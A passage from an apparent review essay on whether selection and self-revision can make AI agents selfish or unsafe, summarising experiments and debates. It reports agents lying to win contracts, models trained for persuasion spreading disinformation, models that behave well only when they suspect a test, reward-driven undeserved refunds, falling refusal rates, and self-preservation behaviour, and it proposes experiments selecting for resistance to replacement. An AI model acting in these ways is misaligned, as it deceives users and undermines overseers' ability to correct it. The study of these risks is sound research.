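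Both sides could be right about this. A bull that dislikes people is fairly safe behind a gate. If it learned to open the gate, it would be more dangerous even though its temper was no worse. Greater intelligence could likewise make an AI system's existing faults more dangerous without giving it any new desires. But Müller and colleagues underrate what breeders have achieved. People selected dogs directly for tameness, which makes them easier to control. Developers could try to do the same with AI systems, provided they can recognise tameness in them.

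In their July reply, Müller and colleagues doubt that developers can do this reliably. They expect evaluation of complex AI systems to be "phenotypic", meaning that developers will judge a system's behavior without understanding what causes it, and so may miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks. A developer who tests it on 100,000 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give the model 100 million tasks, it will fail about 100 times.

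Boudry concedes that developers will probably have to judge AI systems by their behaviour and that this is "not without risk", but adds that breeders judged dogs that way for thousands of years. The comparison leaves out how quickly people can copy software. A breeder who misjudges a puppy has one bad dog and can learn from it before breeding more, whereas a company that misjudges a model may soon be running many copies with the same fault. Common faults can also get through if they mislead the people doing the judging. In Harris's model, deception can spread even though people control reproduction as fully as any dog breeder does.

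Researchers also disagree about whether current models deceive anyone. Müller and colleagues say that models already show skill at deception, and that concealed behaviours set off by hidden triggers in the input can survive ordinary safety training. Boudry attributes most apparent deception to storytelling, since a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would do. Müller and colleagues answer that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it came from evolution or training.

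Boudry and Friederich had already argued that a selfish system might hide its selfishness from breeders, but that this can't explain how selfishness evolved, because the system must already be selfish to hide it. But selection doesn't have to produce the first deceptive system. Training could do so, by imitation or through badly chosen rewards, and selection could then make deception more common. They also argue that a Darwinian account needs selfishness to grow over many generations without developers ever responding effectively. This is a better objection, because people can check whether developers' responses work.

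The two sides also disagree about how much proof governments should wait for before acting. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration and say that people should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry replies that caution has downsides too. For example, several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID itself caused far more clots than the vaccine. Boudry accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve different treatment, but doubts that expertise in machine learning is enough to judge what an AI system would want. Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating agents, so they differ mainly over how worrying ordinary AI development is.

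### Whether corrections reach the next model

Boudry writes that AI companies "invariably" respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases. He cites a post by Will Rinehart, who argues that the race to release new models has also given companies strong reasons to build better tools for alignment (making models behave as intended). Boudry describes newer models' better scores on alignment tests as "domestication working as advertised".

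Better scores may not mean better behaviour elsewhere. Hendrycks warns that AI systems could behave differently after release, so giving them good objectives in training can't rule out deception.

A model might follow the rules whenever it suspects a test and otherwise break them in 40% of scenarios. If it suspects a test 90% of the time, it will break the rules in only 4% of test scenarios. Its predecessor might have broken them in 40% only because it never suspected a test. A tenfold fall in rule-breaking between two models could therefore mean that the second behaves better, or only that it is better at recognising tests.

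Repeated selection could make the problem worse. Developers who keep the versions with the best scores will favour good behaviour, but they will also favour skill at spotting tests if that raises scores. Dog breeders have less to worry about, because a dog doesn't know when someone is assessing it for breeding.

Even if developers always respond to bad behaviour, their response may not work. Müller and colleagues say that hidden triggers can survive safety training, though Boudry points out that they give no reference for this. If the claim is true, retraining could remove only the deception that developers see.

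A correction also has to reach the next model. A tame dog passes on its tameness genetically, but a newly trained AI model may lack its predecessor's good behavior, so developers may have to make the same correction in every generation. If behavior scores improve from one release to the next, that would suggest companies are maintaining their corrections across models, at least in tests.

### What each side would have to show

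Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that the line between breeder and ecosystem scenarios is of little use to regulators until somebody makes it measurable. They propose checking an AI system, including the tools and memory around the model, for five properties:

- It can create new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, code or other parts persist and pass to later versions.
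- Something changes those parts, such as rewriting, further training or merging.
- Rewards, benchmarks, sales or survival favour some versions over others.
- It can act on its surroundings, for example through a browser or cloud computing.

This would show whether a system can evolve, but not whether people control the process. The Darwin Gödel Machine has at least the middle three properties, and its program creates new agents automatically, yet people chose the benchmarks and could stop the run. Rana and Singh's proposed conditions for release address control more directly, because they would bar agents from obtaining cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, and would require developers to be able to revoke any variant.

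To support their view, Boudry and Friederich would need evidence that misbehaviour keeps falling over several generations of increasingly capable models, in ordinary use as well as in tests. They would also need evidence about how open models behave after other people have modified them. If versions that evade controls spread faster than obedient ones, the original developer's good intentions would make little difference.

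Müller and colleagues predict a loss of control but don't say that evolution has already caused one. To show that this loss had begun, they would need evidence that deceptive variants had spread more than otherwise similar honest ones for several generations, despite developers' corrections. Hendrycks would also have to show that competition was the reason, for example by showing that developers who removed the deceptive behaviour lost customers to those who kept it.

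Rana and Singh's proposal for lineage records could help provide this evidence. Developers of high-impact agents would record where each version's prompts, memories, tools, reward models and merged parts came from. Researchers could combine these records with usage data to compare how widely honest and deceptive variants of the same model had spread. To tell whether people had bred the deceptive variants on purpose, researchers would also need to know what those who copied them understood about their behaviour.

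## Experiments with selection among AI agents

In a laboratory, researchers can keep the kind of lineage records that Rana and Singh propose. They start with known agents, decide what successors inherit, and watch what spreads. Several groups have done this with language models. In some experiments, more successful agents leave more copies. In others, each agent only improves itself, so behaviour changes without any variant becoming more common relative to the others.

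### A market for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the clearest cases of selection. In each of 25 rounds, twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered the same arithmetic question, typically finding the difference between two products of five-digit numbers. The agents differed only in their standing instructions, which began as reworded versions of the same two sentences about working for an arithmetic service.

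Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined an agent 500 for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for wrong answers but charged 1 unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the agent wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace it, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's instructions "with variation".

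Under these rules, an agent in the first market breaks even if it is right 80% of the time, and an agent in the second breaks even if it writes 100 tokens per question. The original agents were right 37% of the time and wrote about 310 tokens per question. The average agent was therefore losing more than 200 units a round in either market and would go bankrupt in the fifth round.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times and did ten control runs without selection. The table gives the averages for the first and last rounds.

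| Condition | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The evolved instructions help explain the difference. They came to include lines such as "Work through each problem step by step" where mistakes cost money, and "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory" where tokens did. Language models do long multiplication better if they write out the intermediate results. Because Pilgrim and colleagues had turned off Claude's separate reasoning mode, agents that didn't write them out were close to guessing.

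Accuracy and token use were correlated traits, so selection on one also changed the other. Across 1,751 agents their correlation was 0.82, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It was 0.78 in the control runs alone, so it came from how the model does arithmetic, not from either market. The second market did not reward wrong answers, but accuracy fell there because it depended on the writing that the market charged for.

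This is a problem for Harris's proposal to copy AI systems by objective criteria. A token count is objective, and agents can't change it by flattery, yet selecting by it produced agents that were wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues chose the task because this side effect was predictable, but they expect other correlations to be harder to anticipate. They give the example of models that misbehaved in unrelated ways after being trained to write insecure code. Even a criterion that usually matches what people want can let harmful traits through. In Eicher's simulation, some deceptive beliefs could still take over when test scores and true value had a correlation of 0.8.

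### Separating selection from drift

Repeated rewriting could change instructions in a consistent direction without any selection. For example, a model that tends to add advice about being careful would make agents more accurate whether or not accuracy increased their earnings. The control runs measured this effect. They had no payments or bankruptcies, and in each round the program replaced two randomly chosen agents with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents.

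Accuracy still rose by 29 points in the control runs. This rise was not statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests, but Pilgrim and colleagues say they can't rule out some bias in the rewriting. If the bias is real, it could account for about half of the 57-point rise in the market that fined mistakes. Selection probably added something there, since the final accuracy of 94% was significantly higher than the 67% in the control runs. The other market provides stronger evidence for an effect of selection, because accuracy there fell to 10% even though rewriting alone tended, if anything, to raise it.

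The family trees also suggest selection. In 8 of the 10 runs that charged for tokens, all the final agents descended from just one of the original twenty. This never happened in the control runs, where an average of 6.7 founders still had descendants at the end. Some lineages die out by chance in any population of fixed size, so the difference from the control runs is stronger evidence than the eight runs alone.

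The 25 rounds amounted to far fewer than 25 generations. The market that charged for tokens replaced about 49 agents per run, so each of the twenty places was refilled two or three times on average. The market that fined mistakes replaced only about 19. Behaviour could still change a lot because a single rewrite can turn a talkative agent into a silent one.

Expensive agents disappeared and cheap ones left copies, which was enough to produce these results. Scheming can't explain them, because no agent had the information it would need to plan for its own survival. Pilgrim and colleagues never told the agents how the market paid them or that they could go bankrupt. The agents received no feedback and kept no memory of earlier rounds, and the model that rewrote their instructions had no information about the market either.

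The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and the researchers adjusted some settings after a pilot. Its market also had unusually loose rules, because every answer earned payment and nobody checked the answers. A real customer who noticed that 90% of the answers were wrong would stop paying. The result is therefore most relevant to work that people can't or don't bother to check.

Similar selection can also improve performance. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), a program copies the instructions of wealthy agents with small changes and removes bankrupt agents, much as Pilgrim and colleagues did. But agents in *Economy of Minds* grow wealthy by contributing to successful work, so selection favours useful agents.

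### Training models to win audiences

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, changed models' weights instead of their instructions. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of every text, and twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained each model on the versions the majority preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of both versions.

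After training, the models usually beat their untrained versions, winning up to 57.5% of comparisons. They also usually became less honest, although El and Zou had told them to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The most striking result is a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts. The share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 of the 1,024 test posts. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose 57%, from about 9 to 15. These increases would matter to a company that publishes millions of messages, but most messages contained no detected falsehood before or after training.

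It is also unclear whether dishonesty helped the models win. Qwen's misleading pitches increased by 57% under the simpler training method, but its sales win rate rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Llama's social media posts won more often after training even though disinformation fell from 7.8% to between 5.5% and 6.6%. Dishonesty may sometimes have been a side effect of learning a more persuasive style.

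El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales pitches increased again, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. They also asked real people to compare product descriptions, and people preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases. This confirms that training on simulated customers can make a model more persuasive to real ones, but it does not show that people preferred the misleading descriptions.

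The selection in this experiment was among messages. The successor inherited its parent's weights, which were then trained towards the winning style, and misleading people did not give any model more successors than another. El and Zou also had no control for the effect of training itself, since both of their methods relied on the audience's preferences. Training another copy on messages picked at random would have shown how much of the change came from the audience's choices and how much from training a model on its own output.

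### Agents that bid for contracts

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai et al., 2026), pairs of agents competed for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. In one, a clothing brand wants a website within 14 days for no more than $5,000. One bidder charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges $6,500, so neither can honestly offer what the client wants.

GPT-4o played the client, who saw only what the bidders claimed. It also played an auditor, who compared the claims with the facts but did not influence the outcome. After a session, an agent learned whether it had won, considered why, and rewrote its instructions.

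After one rewrite, GPT-5 won 48% of contracts, up from 6%. Its instructions didn't mention deception, but the share of its turns that contained a lie rose from 64% to 78%, and the share of its sessions with at least one lie rose from 94% to 98%. Both measures also rose for the other five models.

Every model lied in at least 84% of sessions before any agent revised its instructions, so deception was present from the start. Ying and colleagues nonetheless describe the result as "the spontaneous emergence of deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy". An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that, once common, prevents rare alternatives from spreading. Finding one requires letting strategies compete to be copied, but here each agent revised only its own instructions, and did so once.

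The improvement in win rates is also hard to interpret. The client had to choose one of two bidders, but before the rewrite, bidders in each position won at most 12% of contests. This is possible only if the client often rejected both.

In a smaller test on ten scenarios, some agents were advised to be honest because getting caught lying would ruin their reputation. With this advice, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract, though it still said something false in about 40% of its turns. Deceptive strategies transferred better to unfamiliar scenarios than honest ones. Those that Gemini and Qwen developed in one scenario won every contract in nine others, while Qwen's honest strategy won 67%. This is probably because an agent can exaggerate in any sale, whereas an honest pitch depends on what the agent can really offer.

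The clients never found out that they had been misled, so the agents faced no penalty for lying. A real client whose website arrived a week late would notice and might warn others. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents learn to lie more when they are trying to win and nobody checks, but its results may not apply to markets where reputations matter.

Unlike the agents in the arithmetic market, these agents deceived deliberately. In its reflections, Gemini recorded an explicit decision to deceive in 80% of its turns. The ten models in *MemeEconomy* (2026) also responded to pressure as individuals. All of them misbehaved more when the simulation made them economically desperate, by an average of 14.8 percentage points.

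### Games in which winning strategies spread

An older experiment found that selection could favour cooperation, at least with one model. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) gave twelve agents 10 units each and paired them up for twelve rounds. In each pair, one agent could give any amount to the other, which received double that amount. Donors saw how generous the recipient had been when it was last the donor. After the last round, the richest six agents survived, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations.

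Each unit given provides the recipient with 2, so by the rule for indirect reciprocity, helping can benefit the giver if there is more than a 50% chance that others know of it. Agents in this game nearly always had some information about one another, but cooperation grew reliably only in three of the five runs with agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In those three, first-generation agents gave away at least 50% of what they had on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Agents running on GPT-4o became slightly poorer over the generations in every run. Several runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash improved before cooperation collapsed.

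Vallinder and Hughes also let agents pay to destroy part of another agent's wealth, because punishment helps people cooperate. Gemini agents used this option in 14% of encounters and made everyone poorer, while Claude agents used it in 0.06% and ended up richer than before.

Selection may not have caused the rise in cooperation. Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while GPT-4o's were less generous. Generosity could therefore have grown among Claude's agents even if survival had been random, and Vallinder and Hughes did not run a control with random survival to test this. They did find some sign of selection, since the survivors were more generous than the agents they outlasted in six generations of the best Claude run, compared with two generations of the best GPT-4o run.

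Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the strategies in advance. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) introduced a design in which models write strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The strategies then play as fixed computer code, and successful players replace unsuccessful ones until everyone has the same attitude. Without selection, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share of the population, so researchers can use that share as a baseline.

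*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated this with four newer models and three ways of asking for strategies. When the three attitudes were equally common at the start, cooperative strategies won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations. Aggressive strategies always won less often than the 33% expected by chance.

Cooperation did worse when aggressive players started with 8 of the 12 places and the program reversed 10% of moves at random. Aggressive strategies won between 52% and 77% of the time, compared with the 67% expected by chance. Random errors hurt strategies that retaliate, because they respond to accidental moves as if they were deliberate. Asking the models to criticise and improve their strategies also helped the aggressive ones. In the balanced population without errors, it raised their win rate with Claude Sonnet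 4.6 from 2% to 23%.

These games last for 1,000 rounds, so a player can punish a partner who betrays it. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied larger groups whose members can't tell who cooperated. They simulated 512 users, each with one of three AI models and an instruction to act either selfishly or for the group. Users compared their results with those of another user chosen at random and sometimes copied that user's model and instruction. Selection was mild, since a user had a 50% chance of copying someone who had done equally well and at most a 73% chance of copying someone who had done better.

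Group size had a large effect. In one of the games, the program doubles every contribution and divides it equally among the group. A player who contributes 1 unit gets back half a unit in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. After 2,000 generations, 40% of users in groups of four still had the instruction to act for the group, compared with 11% in groups of 64. The small groups achieved 65% of the possible range of collective welfare and the large ones 4%. In a game about using up a shared resource, the small groups achieved 91% and the large ones 15%.

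Willis and colleagues attribute the cooperation in small groups mainly to group selection, since chance sometimes puts several cooperators together. Their simulated users cared only about results and had no brand loyalty or switching costs, so real users might change more slowly. The researchers also supplied the selfish instructions themselves, so the experiment tests whether selfishness spreads once some people have asked for it, not how it would first appear.

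Selfishness can also put agents at a disadvantage. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) reports a simulation of agents with fixed moral outlooks. The moral agents formed coalitions, while the selfish agents treated one another as rivals for reproduction and so fought without allies. One selfish agent attacked another because it was the "same type, most dangerous".

### Selfish behaviour or poor service

An experiment can produce harmful behavior that is not selfish in the sense used here, or deception that never spreads. The table sorts the main studies by what changed and whether selection caused the change.

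| Study | What changed | Selection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Instructions | Among agents | Poor service where only tokens cost money |
| El and Zou | Weights | Among messages, not models | Usually more misleading messages |
| Ying and colleagues | Instructions | None; each agent rewrote its own | More lying and more contracts, but no extra copies |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Strategies | Among agents, mixed with a possible bias in new strategies | More cooperation with one model of three |
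| Zúñiga Bolívar | Shares of fixed strategies | Among agents | Mostly cooperation, less with errors |
| Willis and colleagues | Shares of models and instructions | By imitation among users | Selfishness in large groups |

Pilgrim and colleagues remark that their silent calculators resemble Hendrycks's selfish systems. The calculators were selfish in the broad sense that they spread while customers got wrong answers. But the wrong answers didn't help them spread. An equally brief agent that got the sums right would have spread just as well, so "poor service" is a better description than "selfishness".

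The free-riders in Willis and colleagues' large groups were also selfish in the narrower sense, because they gained by keeping what they would otherwise have shared. This is the best experimental support here for the claim that competition can spread selfishness. However, it concerns agents that serve their own users at other users' expense, not agents that turn against the people they work for.

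The largest gap in these experiments is that none tested whether selection spreads deception. The bidding experiment showed that lying can accompany success, and the arithmetic market showed that successful instructions can spread. Researchers could combine the two designs by copying the instructions of agents that win contracts and letting some clients discover when an agent has lied. If lying still spread when clients could refuse to rehire known liars, Hendrycks's prediction would have much better support.

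### What a test of self-preservation would need

None of these experiments selected for resistance to being switched off, but researchers already have ways to measure it. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) put agents in situations such as handing their work to a replacement. Across 15 models, agents acted to protect themselves in 26.4% of episodes, with rates for individual models ranging from 4% to 64%. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model considers the same replacement decision twice, once as the system in use and once as its possible successor. If the model recommends its own side both times, its position has influenced its advice.

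These tests measure how models behave now, not whether such behaviour spreads. Simulations in which agents can die don't necessarily test that either. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents gathered energy and reproduced without being told to, but they all started with identical prompts, so selection had no inherited prompt differences to act on. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) reports that attacks made up 9–14% of actions under moderate pressure to survive, but disappeared when every agent survived and competed for mates instead. It explains all these behaviours as learned from the models' training data.

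A proper test could adapt the arithmetic market by giving agents longer jobs and having a manager sometimes ask one to hand over to a replacement. The agent could comply or delay. Agents that stayed longer would finish more work and leave more copies, but neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their instructions would know this. In one control, the program would copy and remove agents at random. In another, agents could still try to delay, but the program would remove them on schedule. If attempts to delay increased only when delaying led to more copies, selection would be the likely cause.

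The researchers would then test the evolved agents outside the market, where resisting brings no advantage, using the scenarios from Zhang and colleagues' *SurvAIval* or something similar. In some cases, another system should be available to finish the job, so that the researchers can distinguish an inherited habit of resisting from resistance that only serves the task.

A second version could be closer to what companies do. The program would copy agents only for finishing difficult work, and resisting replacement would bring no benefit. If more persistent agents also tended to resist replacement more, resistance would still increase, just as accuracy fell in the market that charged for tokens.

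Either experiment would have to be much longer than 25 rounds. If a quarter of the agents resisted replacement and left 10% more successors than the others, they would take about 12 generations to become half the population. With twenty agents and two replacements a round, that is roughly 120 rounds, and chance could easily hide a 10% advantage in such a small population. Researchers would need hundreds of agents or a great many runs. They would also need to isolate the experiment from real systems, because a successful experiment would produce agents that are better at avoiding removal.

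## Experiments with agents that change themselves

An agent that revises its own notes, tools or weights can drift from what its makers intended even if it has no rivals. Suppose a customer-service agent saves a record of each conversation with the customer's rating. It grants an undeserved refund, and the customer gives it five stars. When the next complaint arrives, the agent finds that record and offers another refund, which also earns a high rating. After a month, its memory is full of cases in which refunds earned high ratings. The shop's owner, who pays for the refunds, had no part in those ratings.

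Drift can happen even if the agent's experience contains no mistakes. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents build up memories from harmless tasks only, then tested them on harmful tasks. On one set of web tasks, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 17% before it had any memories and 22% afterwards. With GPT-4o, the share rose from 37% to 51%. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the shares were 17% for Claude and 38% for GPT-4o, so the memories' content caused the increase, not the longer prompt. The rise for Claude is small, but all seven models moved in the same direction.

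Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards acting. Memories of finished tasks contain many examples of carrying out a task and none of declining one. The more memories the agent looked up for each task, the more often it behaved unsafely. Its behaviour didn't recover over hundreds of further steps.

### Four paths to misevolution

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) define "misevolution" as self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. They looked for it in four parts of an agent.

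| What changed | Models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and a model that operates a computer | Varied | Less safe in every case, on most or all measures |
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests | Refused 54.4% |
| Tools | Eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | No comparable rate | Unsafe in 65.5% of cases |
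| Workflow (the order of steps) | Qwen2.5-72B | Refused 36.3% of harmful coding requests | Refused 5.6% |

In one experiment on weights, a model set itself coding problems, solved them and trained on the results. The training data contained nothing openly harmful, but the model gradually became less safe over 200 training steps. The computer-operating model stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

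The memory experiment used an agent that summarised its own strategies during three rounds of ordinary programming work. Its refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points. The share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because it failed at some of the requests it no longer refused.

Shao and colleagues also tested whether memories can teach an agent to chase good ratings. They wrote 40 sets of past experiences in which a harmful shortcut had earned high marks, and gave them to seven leading models. In one case, a medical assistant with a record of success at reassuring people told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. On average, the models took the harmful shortcut 71.8% of the time with the memories, and never without them. Because the researchers wrote the memories themselves, the test doesn't measure how often such misleading records arise.

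A longer simulation suggests that an agent's behaviour can worsen naturally. A service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before the change, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

In the tool experiment, an agent wrote a tool for a harmless job and then reused it where security mattered. Either the tool had a security flaw or the agent used it without the necessary checks. There is no matching rate for agents that write a new tool each time, so the 65.5% rate may reflect careless programming more than drift.

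The workflow result has a clearer cause. An automatic search spent 20 rounds looking for the arrangement of steps that solved the most programming problems. The winning workflow made three separate attempts at each problem and then combined them. Nothing in it looked dangerous, but the combining step tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful one.

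### The alignment tipping process

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025, revised February 2026) argues that drift can reinforce itself. If an agent is rewarded for breaking a rule, its record of rewards starts to outweigh its training, which leads to more violations and more such rewards. The paper describes one mechanism for single agents, "self-interested exploration", and one for groups, "imitative strategy diffusion".

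The single agent solved mathematics problems. It lost 0.7 units when it used a coding tool and 0.2 when it reasoned unaided. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Over five rounds, the agent gained experience of easy problems, which it could usually solve without the tool. The researchers tested it on hard problems in each round, and the table gives those results.

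| Model | Tool use, start to round 5 | Accuracy, start to round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% to 47.1% | 32.5% to 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% to 24.8% | 54.8% to 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B trained to use the tool (DPO method) | 59.2% to 28.7% | 62.4% to 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B trained to use the tool (GRPO method) | 57.3% to 17.2% | 59.2% to 45.2% |

The two versions with extra training started out more accurate than plain Qwen3-4B and ended up slightly less accurate. But "self-interested" describes this change poorly. Assuming wrong answers earned nothing, the GRPO version's average earnings on hard problems fell from about 2.5 units to 2.0, because the correct answers it lost were worth more than the tool fees it saved. The other three models also earned less. They had carried a habit over from easy problems to hard ones, where it reduced their reward.

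In a group experiment, Han and colleagues had eight agents running on Qwen3-8B decide in each of three rounds whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%, and otherwise it shrank by 20%. Agents that did not collude kept what they had. Colluding therefore increased an agent's capital on average if the chance of success was above 50%.

When collusion needed four agents to succeed, 76.8% of agents colluded at the start. Two methods of training against collusion cut this to 57.1% and 35.7%, but the rates climbed again as agents saw collusion succeed. In one run with the more effective method, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When collusion needed six or eight agents, early failures discouraged them, and collusion often fell almost to zero. So the same learning process can undo training or reinforce it,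 depending on whether early collusion succeeds.

The colluders exploited a reward, contrary to their training. But under the rules of the game, their success didn't harm the other agents, so their behavior wasn't selfish in the sense of gaining at others' expense.

A six-round bargaining game gave a more mixed result. Some of the eight agents had instructions to push a shared number up, and the others to push it down. Agents increasingly abandoned their assigned side, particularly when in a small minority, and giving up a position to agree with the majority is hardly self-interested. However, a version of Qwen3-4B trained for its role did this at a low rate throughout.

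### Do newer models drift too?

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) report the largest decline in safety among these studies in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. They trained a model to answer as it would have with a harmless remark added to its prompt, then repeated the process, using each trained version as the teacher for the next. The training used only 20 harmful questions, all of which the model answered safely at the start. At the worst stage of training, Qwen3 14B complied with 97% of harmful requests in a separate test, up from 31%, and Phi-4 14B with 94%, up from 26%. Their performance in mathematics didn't decline.

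The figures are peaks, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues took them from the training stage with the worst safety scores. Randomly chosen harmless questions didn't have the effect, but harmless questions picked by a special search did. The effect might therefore be rare in ordinary self-training, but developers couldn't rule it out by checking that each question looked harmless. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones lost more of their caution, so models above that size might lose even more.

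*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about recent models. The researchers built personal assistants on GPT 5.6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5 and gave them access to an imaginary user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. Some assistants could revise their instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback, while otherwise identical ones could not. The self-revising assistants failed 43.9% of the final safety tests, and the others failed none.

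That contrast overstates how much recent models drift, because an automated search had looked for tests that only the self-revising assistants would fail. Across everything the search tried, the self-revising assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the others failed 833 (24%). The difference of eight percentage points is a better estimate, though it still comes from a search for failures. On the final tests, failure rates ranged from 30% for GPT 5.6 Luna to 61% for Kimi K2.5.

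Many failures began as sensible shortcuts. One assistant wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only when asked, though it should have hidden them by default. Others turned a rule that suited one task into a rule for all future tasks.

An agent can also become unsafe because the world changes around it. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models repeatedly edited programs that had to check permission before acting. One way to make such a program faster is to store the result of a check and reuse it. This passed every test until the researchers introduced a new way for permission to lapse, which the stored result didn't reflect. Programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model, did worst in this test. Of 24 programs, 22 acted without authorisation, while the original, slower program remained correct. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended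 instead to fail to do permitted work, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct.

Most of these experiments cover only a few rounds of change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats longer sequences as an open question, especially when the procedure for making improvements also changes. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, add that similar failures in several descendants don't prove that the fault was inherited, because a shared cause might have produced it in each descendant separately.

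### Lost caution, exploited rewards and self-protection

A self-revising agent can get worse in at least three ways. It can lose caution and carry out requests it would once have refused, without gaining anything. It can exploit its rewards by doing whatever earns good feedback, even when this goes against the interests of the people it works for. Or it can start to protect itself, by trying to stay in operation or to stop people from undoing its changes. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang and colleagues sort self-protection into four forms: arguing openly, delaying, covertly misleading overseers, and interfering with the mechanism that would remove the agent.

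Most of the evidence concerns agents becoming less cautious. It includes the falling refusal rates in three of the four paths that Shao and colleagues studied, the effect of harmless memories, and the results from repeated self-training. The refunds and the misplaced medical reassurance are cases of agents exploiting rewards. The unauthorised actions by GPT-5.6 Sol's programs fit neither description well, because they came from an assumption that was no longer true.

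None of these experiments measured whether agents became more likely to protect themselves. Evidence from other research is thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found two studies of self-preservation and judged their evidence weak. Both put models in very leading situations, and in one of them a harmful action was the only way for the model to preserve its goal. The models may have been solving the problem they were given rather than trying to protect themselves.

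Researchers could test whether an agent becomes more self-protective by running the *SurvAIval* scenarios on it before and after it revises itself. They would have to account for the bias towards acting, because an agent that has become more likely to push on with its tasks may delay a shutdown for that reason alone.

The kinds of drift already seen could still matter for selection. In Das and colleagues' final tests, self-revising assistants completed 47.2% of tasks, compared with 35.7% for the others, so users who kept the more productive assistants would also keep the less cautious ones. Productivity and lower caution would be correlated traits, like accuracy and token use in the arithmetic market. Exploiting rewards is closer to selfishness. If an owner copied the service agents with the best ratings, giving away refunds would help an agent spread at the owner's expense. But such selection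 would require a population of agents and a rule for copying them, and these experiments had neither.

### How much the remedies recovered

Researchers have tested several remedies, with very different results. The table gives those with figures for comparison.

| Remedy | Before the agent changed | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent that memories are for reference only | 99.4% of harmful requests refused | 54.4% | 66.9% |
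| The same reminder, for misleading records of success | 0% harmful shortcuts | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| A safety instruction in the workflow's combining step | 36.3% of harmful requests refused | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Checking saved skills when the agent writes and reuses them | No harm in a trial run | Harm in 21.3% of later harmless tasks | 4.0% |
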